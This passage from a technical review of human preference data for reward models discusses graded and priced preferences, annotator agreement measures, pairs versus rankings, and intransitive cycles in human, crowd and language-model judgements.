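With the scaled loss, using preference strength raised the RewardBench score by about one point, whether or not the model had first been trained on ratings. Training on ratings worked about as well as training on graded preferences, and combining them worked best. These differences are small given that each score has a standard error of roughly half a point. RewardBench also checks only which response the reward model scores higher, so it doesn't measure whether the gaps between scores are the right size.

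### Learning what "slightly better" means

The margin and scaled losses use numbers that someone picked by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn cut-offs between the grades from the data. For a score gap $s$ and cut-offs $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$, the chance of grade $k$ is

$$P(\text{grade } k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-s) - \sigma(\zeta_k-s)$$

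with $\zeta_4$ set to infinity. Matching cut-offs below zero cover preferences for the other response, and the zone in the middle stands for near-ties. With cut-offs at 0.3, 1.5 and 3, this loss would put B ahead by 0.63 in the 60–40 example.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 made 433 mistakes on RewardBench with plain Bradley-Terry loss and 282 with the new loss. When the model was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by an average of 3.8 points with Bradley-Terry and 0.5 with the new loss. Part of the drop in this gap may only reflect smaller scores overall, because the new method penalises large cut-offs.

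The new loss has a less consistent advantage over other losses that use grades. Its best version had the highest average in seven of the twelve combinations of three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks.

On 448 held-out pairs, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best results from older losses, with cut-offs added afterwards, were 16.1% and 48.7%. But near-ties are common in HelpSteer2. Going by the distribution that Wang and colleagues report, always predicting "no difference" would score about 22% and 55%, so the model has learned something about preference strength, but not a great deal.

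### Asking what an improvement is worth

RewardBench can't show whether preference strength leads to better trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum tested this by asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They chose money because 5 dollars is worth five times as much as 1 dollar, which isn't necessarily true of grades of 5 and 1. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Annotators reported that naming a price took 6–10% longer than simply choosing a response.

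In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also state which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO that fits score gaps to the prices picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In a full training run, the two methods picked the right response about equally often on held-out pairs (51.6% and 51.1%). When each pair was weighted by its price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, so the model trained with prices had improved mainly on the pairs that annotators considered important.

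The annotators did not pay, and people often overstate what they would spend. Whitfill and Slocum also suggest dividing each annotator's prices by their standard deviation to put all annotators on one scale. This removes differences in how people use money, but also any real difference in how much they care overall. In the 60–40 example, if the second group felt more strongly about everything, the adjustment could make A the winner again.

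### A graded pair against a plain ranking

A graded pair can record how strongly an annotator prefers one response to the other, which a plain ranking omits. The two annotators at the start of this section gave identical rankings, but if asked to compare A with B, one would answer "slightly better" and the other "much better". The graded pair contains nothing about C and D, and the accuracy of its grade depends on the annotator's sense of the scale.

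An annotator who has ranked four responses could also grade how much better each one is than the next, which adds three judgments but no reading. InstructGPT's contractors gave ratings alongside their rankings. These ratings could have distinguished rankings of similar responses from rankings with large differences in quality, but the loss did not use them.

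## How consistent annotators are in pair and ranking tasks

Rankings and grades add detail to a plain choice, but the detail is useful only if annotators would give much the same answers again. Researchers test this in three ways:

- Agreement between annotators is how often two people give the same answer about the same responses.
- Self-agreement is how often one person gives the same answer twice, ideally after enough time to forget the first.
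- Split-half reliability concerns the final scores. Researchers divide the judgements of each item at random into two halves, calculate a set of scores from each half, and correlate the two sets.

These measures can differ widely within one dataset. In the earlier example of opposed tastes for technical explanations, two people agreed on a pair 50% of the time, while one person asked twice gave the same answer 79% of the time. Split-half reliability also depends on how many people take part, because averaging reduces noise. If single annotators' ratings correlate at 0.5, the averages of two groups of ten correlate at 0.91.

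### Why the figures are hard to compare

Suppose one annotator ranks four responses A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. They put no response in the same place, but they order four of the six pairs the same way, or 67%. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings is 0.33 and Spearman's is 0.60.

Kappa corrects for agreement by luck. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

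$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa depends on how much agreement is expected by chance. Agreement of 73% gives a kappa of about 0.45 with two equally likely answers and about 0.59 with three, counting a tie as the third. Weighted kappa also gives partial credit for answers that are close but not identical.

The same judgments can produce different kappas. At the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, a yearly competition, judges ranked five translations of each sentence. The organisers calculated kappa by assuming that random judges would tie two translations a third of the time. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, pointed out that random clicking on the five rank labels would produce ties a fifth of the time, and that real judges tied 17% of pairs. Using the real frequencies lowered kappa from 0.49 to 0.45. Leaving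 out comparisons with a human translation, which judges could usually recognise as better, lowered it to 0.40.

The gap between measures can be larger still. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judged computer-generated gestures. Pairwise comparisons had an intraclass correlation, another common measure of reliability, of 0.77 and a weighted kappa of 0.23. For ratings, the intraclass correlation was 0.62 and weighted kappa was 0.14. Pairwise comparisons scored higher on both measures, but comparing the intraclass correlation for ratings with the weighted kappa for pairs would suggest the opposite.

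### Agreement on language-model responses

The contractors who ranked responses for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other 73% of the time when judging summaries. The contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the single average doesn't show whether they agreed less on longer rankings.

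For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, ranging from 0.86 for multilingual items to 0.90 for programming. They describe this as strong reliability and credit careful recruitment, quality control and outlier filtering. But they calculated kappa after the cleaning step described earlier, which drops outlying judgements and the most divisive items.

This filtering creates agreement by itself. If three annotators picked among the six options at random, it would discard 72% of the items, and the rest would have a weighted kappa of about 0.8. The real annotators did better than chance, and in HelpSteer2-Preference, filtering raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.88. The 0.49 is the better guide to how consistently people judge, because the 0.88 measures agreement only in the labels that were released after filtering.

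Fewer papers report how often annotators agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measures this for chatbot responses. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
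|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time would repeat a two-way choice 68% of the time. This scale also had an "about the same" option, and switching to it counted as a change, so some of the 32% may have moved only from a slight preference to none. But the researchers chose pairs with substantial differences, which should have made the choices easier.

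Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones, as expected. With so few pairs, the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so its size is very uncertain. The researchers still considered slight preferences too unreliable to use and tested their reward model only on strong ones. If the pattern holds, a ranking that forces people to order nearly equal responses will contain many choices they would reverse a few days later. A single comparison between nearly equal responses has the same problem, but a ranking of nine responses includes more such pairs.

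### Relative judgements against absolute ones

Most of the evidence cited in favour of pairs compares them with ratings. At best, it shows that relative judgements are more consistent than absolute ones. It can't show that pairs are more consistent than rankings, because rankings are also relative judgements.

The best-known result comes from *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), which compared two ways of having crowd workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 words and short phrases were. One method used a nine-point rating scale. In the other, workers picked the most positive and the most negative of four terms. With about 64,000 annotations per method, split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst choices reached 0.95 with only 30% as many annotations.

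But Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted a choice among four terms as one annotation. To reach a reliability of 0.95, workers made three best-worst choices per term in each half of the data, or 12 readings per term, while ratings took 10. Best-worst scaling therefore has no advantage at that reliability when compared by amount of reading. This hardly matters for single words, but reading is a large part of the work of judging chatbot responses.

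The ratings were also unstable over time. When a worker rated the same term again, a few minutes to a few days later, the rating changed in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points. Ratings were especially unreliable for positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong". Split-half reliability for these phrases was 0.17 with ratings and 0.79 with best-worst choices, although the best-worst choices involved four times as much reading.

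Comparing chatbot responses in pairs has no clear advantage over rating them separately. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses in two formats. The students rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and at another time chose the better response in each pair and marked how much better it was. Two students judged each item.

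| Measure of agreement | Separate ratings | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the scores given | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same answer about which response is better, ties included | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa on which response is better | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Students' direct comparisons matched the preferences implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time (a kappa of 0.50). The pairs that students disagreed on most were also mostly different in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks may measure different things, or different aspects of quality. Because each person answered only once in each format, ordinary inconsistency could also explain part of the mismatch.

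Seeing two texts together helps people apply the same standard to both. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three settings, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is on the same scale as kappa.

| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
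|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choose the better of two, without marking errors | 0.238 | 0.240 |

When two translations contained the same error, translators marked it the same way in both 27% of the time if they judged the translations separately and 68% of the time if they judged them side by side (45% and 79% for German). But simply choosing between two translations side by side, the task closest to ordinary preference data, barely improved agreement over judging one translation at a time. Its main advantage is that it costs less than marking errors, by about a third according to Song and colleagues' estimate.

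Other studies find larger benefits from pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality. The rank correlation between each expert and the group consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. One rater gave the lowest or highest mark 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Pairs avoid such differences in how people use a scale, and so would rankings.

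A simple enough absolute question can also produce more consistent answers than a relative one. *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008) reported on an earlier year of the translation competition, which repeated some items and recorded the time taken.

| Task | Agreement between judges | Self-agreement | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank whole sentences, usually five at once | 57.8% (kappa 0.37) | 69.1% (0.54) | 18 seconds |
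| Rank short phrases | 67.1% (0.51) | 82.5% (0.74) | 10 seconds |
| Accept or reject short phrases | 82.1% (0.64) | 92.8% (0.86) | 8.5 seconds |

Accepting or rejecting phrases was faster and more consistent than ranking them, but it can't show which of two acceptable phrases is better. The year before, judges had scored the fluency and accuracy of whole sentences, taking 26 seconds per sentence, with a kappa of no more than 0.25. The difficulty of the question therefore seems to matter as much as whether it is relative or absolute.

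### What pairs and ratings cost

Studies also differ on whether comparing pairs is faster than rating. In the gesture study, annotators finished a page of pairs about 6 seconds faster than a page of ratings. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports no significant difference in time between the two methods for the eight people who judged captions.

Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, tested four ways of scoring the same eight texts written by language models, as well as written and spoken comments. Five people used each scoring method and were paid 12 euros an hour.

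| Method | Minutes per person | Cost per person | Judgements | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 61.4 | €12.28 | 280 | 13 |
| Best-worst choice among four | 38.2 | €7.65 | 28 | 82 |
| Yes-or-no statement | 32.6 | €6.52 | 80 | 24 |
| Rating | 26.4 | €5.29 | 80 | 20 |

Pairwise comparison took the most time per person but the least per judgement. Participants compared all 28 possible pairs of the eight texts on ten criteria, while those who rated texts saw each text only once. Comparing only a selection of pairs would have taken much less time. Best-worst choices had an advantage in time per person because participants judged only two criteria, honesty and comprehensibility.

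Popp and colleagues also estimated that distinguishing the eight texts would take 13 people with ratings and 187 with pairs, which would make pairs 33 times as expensive. The estimate is based on only five people per method, so this ratio could easily be far off. The study didn't test whether people would give the same answers again, so the cheapest method may not be the most reliable.

### Pairs against rankings

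Very few studies compare pairs with rankings directly, and none seems to have given the same people the same chatbot responses in both formats.

Bojar and colleagues ran the closest test with machine-written text. They took 63 sentences that two English-to-Czech systems had translated and whose translations judges had ranked in sets of five. Six people, including the main developers of both systems, then compared just the two systems' translations. The average kappa between them was 0.41, compared with 0.44 between judges in the ranking task for that language pair. Comparing two translations instead of five therefore didn't visibly improve agreement.

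The comparison is unfair to pairs, though, because the rankings included human translations, which were easy to place, while the two systems in the pairwise test were hard to tell apart. The pair judges also had to distinguish "both fine" from "both wrong", but merging these answers left the average kappa at 0.41. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) note that judges who see the same pair of translations twice have a low level of agreement with themselves, so the inconsistency isn't limited to rankings.

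Holmes, Black and Morin wrote *Marking reliability studies 2017* at Ofqual, England's exam regulator. According to Tes, the study compared ordinary marking with pairwise comparison and with ranking students' longer answers. Schools Week quotes its finding that pairs could match the predictive accuracy of two examiners' rank ordering "with significantly less time invested". This is direct evidence against the assumption that ranking saves time, at least for trained examiners reading essays. Ranking may have taken longer because ordering a whole pile requires a lot of rereading.

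In robotics, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found better results from comparing groups than pairs. Expert users trained simulated robots by comparing either pairs or groups of behaviours for 21 minutes. The group interface produced 86.7% more preferences in that time and a better robot in seven of ten sessions. The first figure overstates the gain if the preferences overlap, as pairs from a ranking do. The second could be due to chance, since one of two equally good interfaces would win at least seven of ten sessions 34% of the time. The group interface also suggested which behaviours to compare, so the interfaces differed in more than the size of the comparisons.

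At 18 seconds per translation, ranking five takes 90 seconds. By the earlier formula, a ranking of five nearly equal items is equivalent to 5.4 independent pairs, so comparing pairs would be as fast only if each pair took about 17 seconds. That is little time to read a source sentence and two translations, so this rough estimate favours rankings, assuming judges are as careful with five translations as with two.

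### The middle of a ranking

Annotators probably make more mistakes in the middle of a ranking than at the ends, even if they pay equal attention throughout. A response in the middle can move up or down, while the best one can only move down. Under the Plackett-Luce model, suppose four responses have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. An annotator puts them in the right place this often:

| True place | Right place |
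|---|---|
| First | 64% |
| Second | 46% |
| Third | 48% |
| Last | 70% |

Each pair of neighbouring responses is ordered correctly 73% of the time, including the middle pair, so errors in the position given to a response don't prove that annotators neglected the middle. A fair test would measure whether people order the two middle responses less consistently within a ranking than when they see only those two. The ranking studies above report agreement for all pairs together, which hides any such effect.

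Individual rankings can be badly inconsistent. Bojar and colleagues found a judge who had ranked identical Czech sentences from two systems second and fifth. When ranking them again, the judge placed them fifth and fourth.

Ties could prevent arbitrary orderings like these, but annotators vary widely in how often they use them. In the aesthetics study, some experts never declared a tie, while others did so in up to 26% of pairs. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* attributes this to ties hiding real differences in quality, but less careful annotators may also be more likely to press "tie".

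### Text length, order on screen and fatigue

Agreement falls as texts get longer. When Bojar and colleagues left out human translations, kappa between judges was above 0.4 only for source sentences of up to about ten words, and half of the sentences had more than twenty. Song and colleagues also found that side-by-side agreement was highest on the shortest third of their texts. Chatbot responses often exceed a hundred words, so annotators may agree less on them than judges did on translations.

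Bojar and colleagues recommend showing fewer translations at once when sentences are long. This is sensible, but their data include sentences of different lengths in lists of the same length, so we can't tell from them how much a shorter list would improve agreement.

The order of responses on the screen seems to have little effect on average in pairwise comparisons. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the mean preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, where negative numbers favour the first response. The mean for programming was −0.13, which is also small, and Wang and colleagues note that an uneven assignment of models to the two positions could explain it. The students in the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev chose the first response 43% of the time and the second 37% of the time. But the first responses had also received more top marks when students rated each response separately, so they were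 probably better. These averages for pairs don't measure order effects in a list of nine responses, which has many more positions that could attract or lose attention.

Annotators also tire when comparing pairs. Three of the five people who compared all 28 pairs for Popp and colleagues called the task tedious or exhausting, and some participants started skimming because they kept seeing the same texts. Those who made best-worst choices complained less about repetition and more about the difficulty of picking a best and a worst. Ranking avoids the repetition of comparing every pair because it shows each text once.

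A study of school examiners offers a model for testing these effects on chatbot responses. In *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*, fifteen English examiners each judged 100 pairs of essays and ranked eight packs of ten. Each examiner read 200 essays for the pairs, counting repeats, and only 80 for the packs, but by the formula for nearly equal items, the eight packs would give about as much information as 113 independent pairs. The pairs and packs came from separate sets of 150 essays, whereas the experiment on attention proposed earlier could use the same chatbot responses for both tasks. It could also measure consistency by repeating some of each task after a few days.

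## Whether human choices form a consistent order

Someone can give the same answers every time and still have no consistent order of preference. Preferences are transitive if whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An annotator who always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A doesn't have transitive preferences, because they form a cycle.

Pairwise comparisons can record a cycle that a ranking would hide. If this annotator has to rank the three responses, the result might be A, B, C, which leaves out the preference for C over A. Comparing the three pairs separately allows eight combinations of answers, of which six match the six possible rankings and two are cycles. How much the lost information matters depends on how many cycles reflect real preferences, because mistakes produce cycles too.

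### Cycles that come from mistakes

An annotator who compares three responses in pairs and flips a coin for each pair produces a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cycles.

Now suppose the annotator's true order is A, B, C and each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Getting only the comparison of A with C wrong produces one cycle, with probability $p^2(1-p)$. Getting that comparison right and the other two wrong produces the reverse cycle, with probability $p(1-p)^2$. Together:

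$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

| Chance of a right answer on each pair | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 19% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 84% | 13% |
| 95% | 5% |

The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to the 80% row. People with this level of self-agreement would produce cycles in 16% of triples even if each had a perfectly consistent order in mind, so finding cycles at that rate would not be evidence of cyclic preferences.

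The formula treats all pairs as equally hard. Under Bradley-Terry with scores of 2, 1 and 0, people make fewer mistakes about A and C, which are further apart, and the cycle rate is 12.7%. The two directions are then equally common, at about 6.4% each. This holds for any Bradley-Terry scores, because the log-odds around a cycle are score differences that add up to zero:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

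An excess of cycles in one direction is evidence against Bradley-Terry, but it doesn't prove that anyone has a cyclic preference. An annotator who has a consistent order for three responses but errs on 16% of pairs, however far apart the responses are, produces one cycle 11.3% of the time and its reverse 2.2% of the time.

### Counting circular triads

The statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith devised a way to count cycles when a judge has compared every pair in a set of K items. If three items don't form a cycle, exactly one of them beats the other two. An item with $s$ wins beats both others in $s(s-1)/2$ triples, so the number of cycles, or circular triads, is

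$$T = \binom{K}{3} - \sum_i \frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}$$

Suppose an annotator's answers about the four explanations of the sky fit the order A, B, C, D, except that the annotator prefers D to A. A and B then have two wins each, while C and D have one each. There are four triples, so the formula gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 cycles. One is among A, B and D, and the other is among A, C and D.

The coefficient of consistency is $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T$ is the number of cycles and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. It is 1 when there are no cycles. Random answers give an average of 0.5 with four responses ($K = 4$) and 0.3 with nine ($K = 9$), so a coefficient of 0.5 is better than chance for nine responses but not for four.

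The coefficient depends on the number of cycles, not the number of wrong answers. The annotator above gets a coefficient of 0, although five of the six answers fit one order, because two cycles is the maximum for four responses. If the annotator had instead reversed only A and B, the answers would fit the order B, A, C, D and the coefficient would be 1. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), give a more extreme example with 102 items, where reversing one pair creates either one cycle or a hundred, depending on the pair.

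A high coefficient also doesn't mean that the judge is reliable. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) that a judge could shuffle the items at random and answer every question from the shuffled order. The answers would contain no cycles, but a second shuffle would produce an unrelated ranking.

### Transitivity of choice probabilities

People don't always make the same choice, so researchers also define transitivity for probabilities. Here $p(A,B)$ is the chance that one person chooses A over B, or the share of a crowd that does. The definition applies when $p(A,B)$ and $p(B,C)$ are both at least one half.

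- Weak stochastic transitivity requires $p(A,C)$ to be at least one half as well.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires $p(A,C)$ to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. Bradley-Terry always meets this condition.

A different test checks whether the figures could come from a mixture of orders, either because orders differ between people or because one person's order changes between occasions. Any single order agrees with at most two of the three choices in the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, so in a mixture of orders the shares for those three choices add up to at most 200%.

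| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Possible for a mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 88% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 88% | 60% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No | No | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | Yes | No | No |

In the bottom row, most choices favour A over B, B over C and A over C. But the shares around the cycle are 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 30% for C over A, which add up to 210%. If a person has some order on every occasion, and prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, they must prefer A to C at least 80% of the time, whereas the share here is only 70%.

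The row with 60%, 88% and 60% comes from Xing, who used it to show that a reward model can contradict a majority preference even when the majorities contain no cycle. A majority prefers A to each of the other two responses. But A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while B wins 64% because of its large majority over C. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit orders the responses by their total wins, so it scores B 0.12 higher than A, although 60% of people prefer A. Uneven attention could produce this pattern if C's flaws are obvious next to B and A's advantages are harder to see. Splitting rankings into pairs doesn't help, because pairs with the same shares give the same scores.

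### Cycles that come from pooling people

Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a group can have cyclic majorities even if every member has a consistent order. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

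An analyst can split rankings into pairs and recover the three majorities in a cycle of this kind, and the rankings also show that each annotator has a consistent order. Unlinked pairs show only the majorities, which could equally come from a population in which everyone has the same cyclic preference and answers wrongly a third of the time.

Linking each person's answers can separate the two cases. If everyone judges all three pairs, nobody in Condorcet's population gives cyclic answers except by mistake. In the population with the shared cyclic preference, a third of people give cyclic answers. Rankings erase cycles in one person's preferences, but pooling different people's rankings can still produce cycles.

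### Can one person have a cyclic preference?

A person can arrive at a cycle by ignoring small differences. Suppose three responses differ in accuracy and readability:

| Response | Accuracy | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 3 |

An annotator's choices can form a cycle even if the annotator applies a rule without error. Suppose the rule is to pick the more accurate response if accuracy differs by 2 points or more, and the more readable one otherwise. Response P is 1 point more accurate than Q, and Q is 1 point more accurate than R, but R is the most readable and P the least. The annotator picks Q over P and R over Q because they are more readable, but picks P over R because P is 2 points more accurate.

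The psychologist Amos Tversky looked for this pattern in 1969, using five lotteries. From each lottery to the next, the chance of winning rose slightly and the prize shrank slightly. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment and the long dispute that followed. Tversky first tested 18 students and kept the eight who seemed likely to show cycles. These students favoured the bigger prize when two lotteries were next to each other in the series, and the better chance of winning when the lotteries were furthest apart. They then judged each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions.

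Researchers have since reanalysed the same choices and reached very different totals.

| Analysis | Participants out of eight who failed |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity, Tversky's own test | 5 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity, corrected test from 1985 | 1 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity, newer version of the corrected test | 3 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity, Bayesian test from 2014 | 6 |
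| Mixture of orders, Regenwetter and colleagues | At most 2 |
| Mixture of orders, Bayesian test from 2014 | 3 |

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without having cyclic preferences. In their example, a student repeatedly asks an adviser to choose between two of three meeting places. Two thirds of the time, the adviser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A when offered each pair. She always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her choices are transitive on each day, but over the term they form a cycle like the one in Condorcet's majorities. An annotator who cares most about accuracy on some days and about tone on others could produce the same pattern.

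Regenwetter and colleagues tested many published datasets for a mixture of orders and found violations no more often than chance would produce. But Ranyard and colleagues report that in four replications of Tversky's experiment, Bayesian tests gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20% of participants and against a mixture of orders for about a quarter. *Risky decision making* (2016), by contrast, lists newer studies that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. Both sides cite the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues, in which weak stochastic transitivity fitted the choices of all participants, but a model that produces cycles also fitted four of them well.

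A minority of people probably do have cyclic preferences between lotteries designed to produce cycles. We can't infer from this how common such preferences are for chatbot responses, because Tversky's lotteries had exactly two qualities with a steady trade-off between them, and few sets of responses are so regular.

### Cycles in Arena votes

Xing tested whether votes on Arena contain more cycles than chance would produce. Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 language models, then excluded ties (31% of the votes) and any pair of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

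The test fits one score to each model and measures the cyclic part, which is the share of the variation in log-odds that the scores can't explain. In Condorcet's example it would be 100%, because the three responses get equal scores, which explain none of the two-thirds majorities. In the Arena votes it was 4.2%. Chance variation also creates a cyclic part, so Xing simulated votes from the fitted scores 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them.

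The cycles are probably real, but they make little difference. Giving each model a single score loses 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after a correction for noise, and a vote can carry at most 1 bit. The evidence for the cycles is weaker if ties count as half a win for each side, because the 0.8% then rises to 6%.

Among the topics, the cyclic part was largest for programming, at 8.1% compared with the 4.5% expected from noise. For mathematics, it did not exceed the level expected from noise. Xing suggests that programming answers take more attention to evaluate, but each topic had so few votes that even the programming result could be due to chance.

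None of this shows that any visitor has a cyclic preference. The votes pool many people and prompts, so cycles can arise as they do in Condorcet's example. If one model is best at programming, another at poetry and a third at history, the overall majorities can form a cycle even if all visitors agree about every response. The test also compares models, whereas a reward model has to score responses to the same prompt.

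### Why direct measurements are missing

No published study seems to have counted how often one person's choices among three chatbot responses form a cycle, and the usual datasets can't be used to find out. HelpSteer3-Preference has two responses per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. InstructGPT's annotators saw up to nine responses per prompt, but they ranked them, and a ranking can't contain a cycle.

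In a simple experiment, each annotator would judge all three pairs from a set of three responses, with other prompts in between, and judge some of the pairs again a few days later. The repeated pairs would show how often annotators change their minds, and so how many cycles to expect from error alone. If error alone produced cycles in 16% of triples, about 215 triples, or 645 comparisons, would be enough to distinguish that from a true rate of 21% by two standard errors.

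### Cycles in the choices of model judges

Language models often replace human annotators, and researchers have measured their cycles directly. These figures describe models, not people.

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models, none of them now current, compare long answers to the same question. GPT-4o's choices formed cycles in 4.7% of the testable triples, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. The 25% baseline for random choices doesn't apply here, because Jahan and colleagues left out triples in which the first two choices already ruled out a cycle. If they left out all such triples, random choices would produce cycles in half of the rest, far more often than the models did. The models' rates would be lower if the excluded triples counted, so they shouldn't be compared with the 16% estimated above for people.

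Pokharel and colleagues had three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) decide which of two households should get housing help first, or which of two emergency patients was more urgent. The Llama model had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. The Qwen model had the most cycles on three of them, yet its final rankings changed the least from run to run on all four.

They also found that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the number of cases grew, whereas in their Bradley-Terry simulation it fell towards zero. This contrast is weak evidence about the models, because the smaller sets were random samples of the larger ones, and a random sample has on average the same share of cyclic triples as the full set, whoever the judge is. In the simulation, adding items also widened the range of scores, which made most comparisons easier.

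Chawla and colleagues asked whether models' inconsistencies are just noise around a single order. Seven models compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the two options. In nearly every case, the models' choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more than any single set of scores with independent noise could explain. The violations remained when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately.

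A mixture of several orders usually predicted unseen choices as well as a single order or better. In the mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about city populations, the main order ranked Denver 41st of 50 cities, but two other orders, which together accounted for 41% of the model's choices, ranked it third. City populations have a true order, so these inconsistencies can only be errors, and they don't cancel out as random errors would. For crowdsourced human answers to the car dilemmas, the same method found three orders with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The order with the largest weight favored protecting children and pregnant women, and the next favored protecting people of high status. Because those answers came from many people, they are evidence of disagreement between people rather than of cyclic preferences in any one person.

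### Models that can represent cycles

A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent a cycle, such as A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Any scores will misorder at least one of the three pairs, so accuracy on a cyclic triple can't exceed two-thirds.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each response $i$ has two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the log-odds of preferring response $i$ to response $j$ are

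$$a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

If $b$ is 1 for every response, the log-odds become $a_i - a_j$, as in Bradley-Terry. If the three responses are instead spaced equally around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next 70% of the time (log-odds of 0.87), forming a cycle. Longer lists of numbers can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues built artificial cycles from UltraFeedback by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of these preferences correctly, while Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50% and 63%. This shows that the method can represent cycles, but it doesn't show whether people's preferences contain them.

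On RewardBench, the best version of their model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. A single score could order every RewardBench pair correctly, so the gain can't come from representing cycles in the test. When they used the preference models to train chatbots, the new method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 before correction for length, but after the correction it did worse than Bradley-Terry in all four comparisons at the end of training.

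When pairwise preferences form a cycle, no single response is best, so the developer still has to choose a target for training the language model. Nash learning trains it toward a mix of responses that no other response or mix beats more than half the time. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the original model, the Nash mix is 20% A, 20% B and 60% C. C gets the largest share because it beats A, which would otherwise dominate given its large majority over B. Bradley-Terry would score A highest, because A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and C wins 50%.

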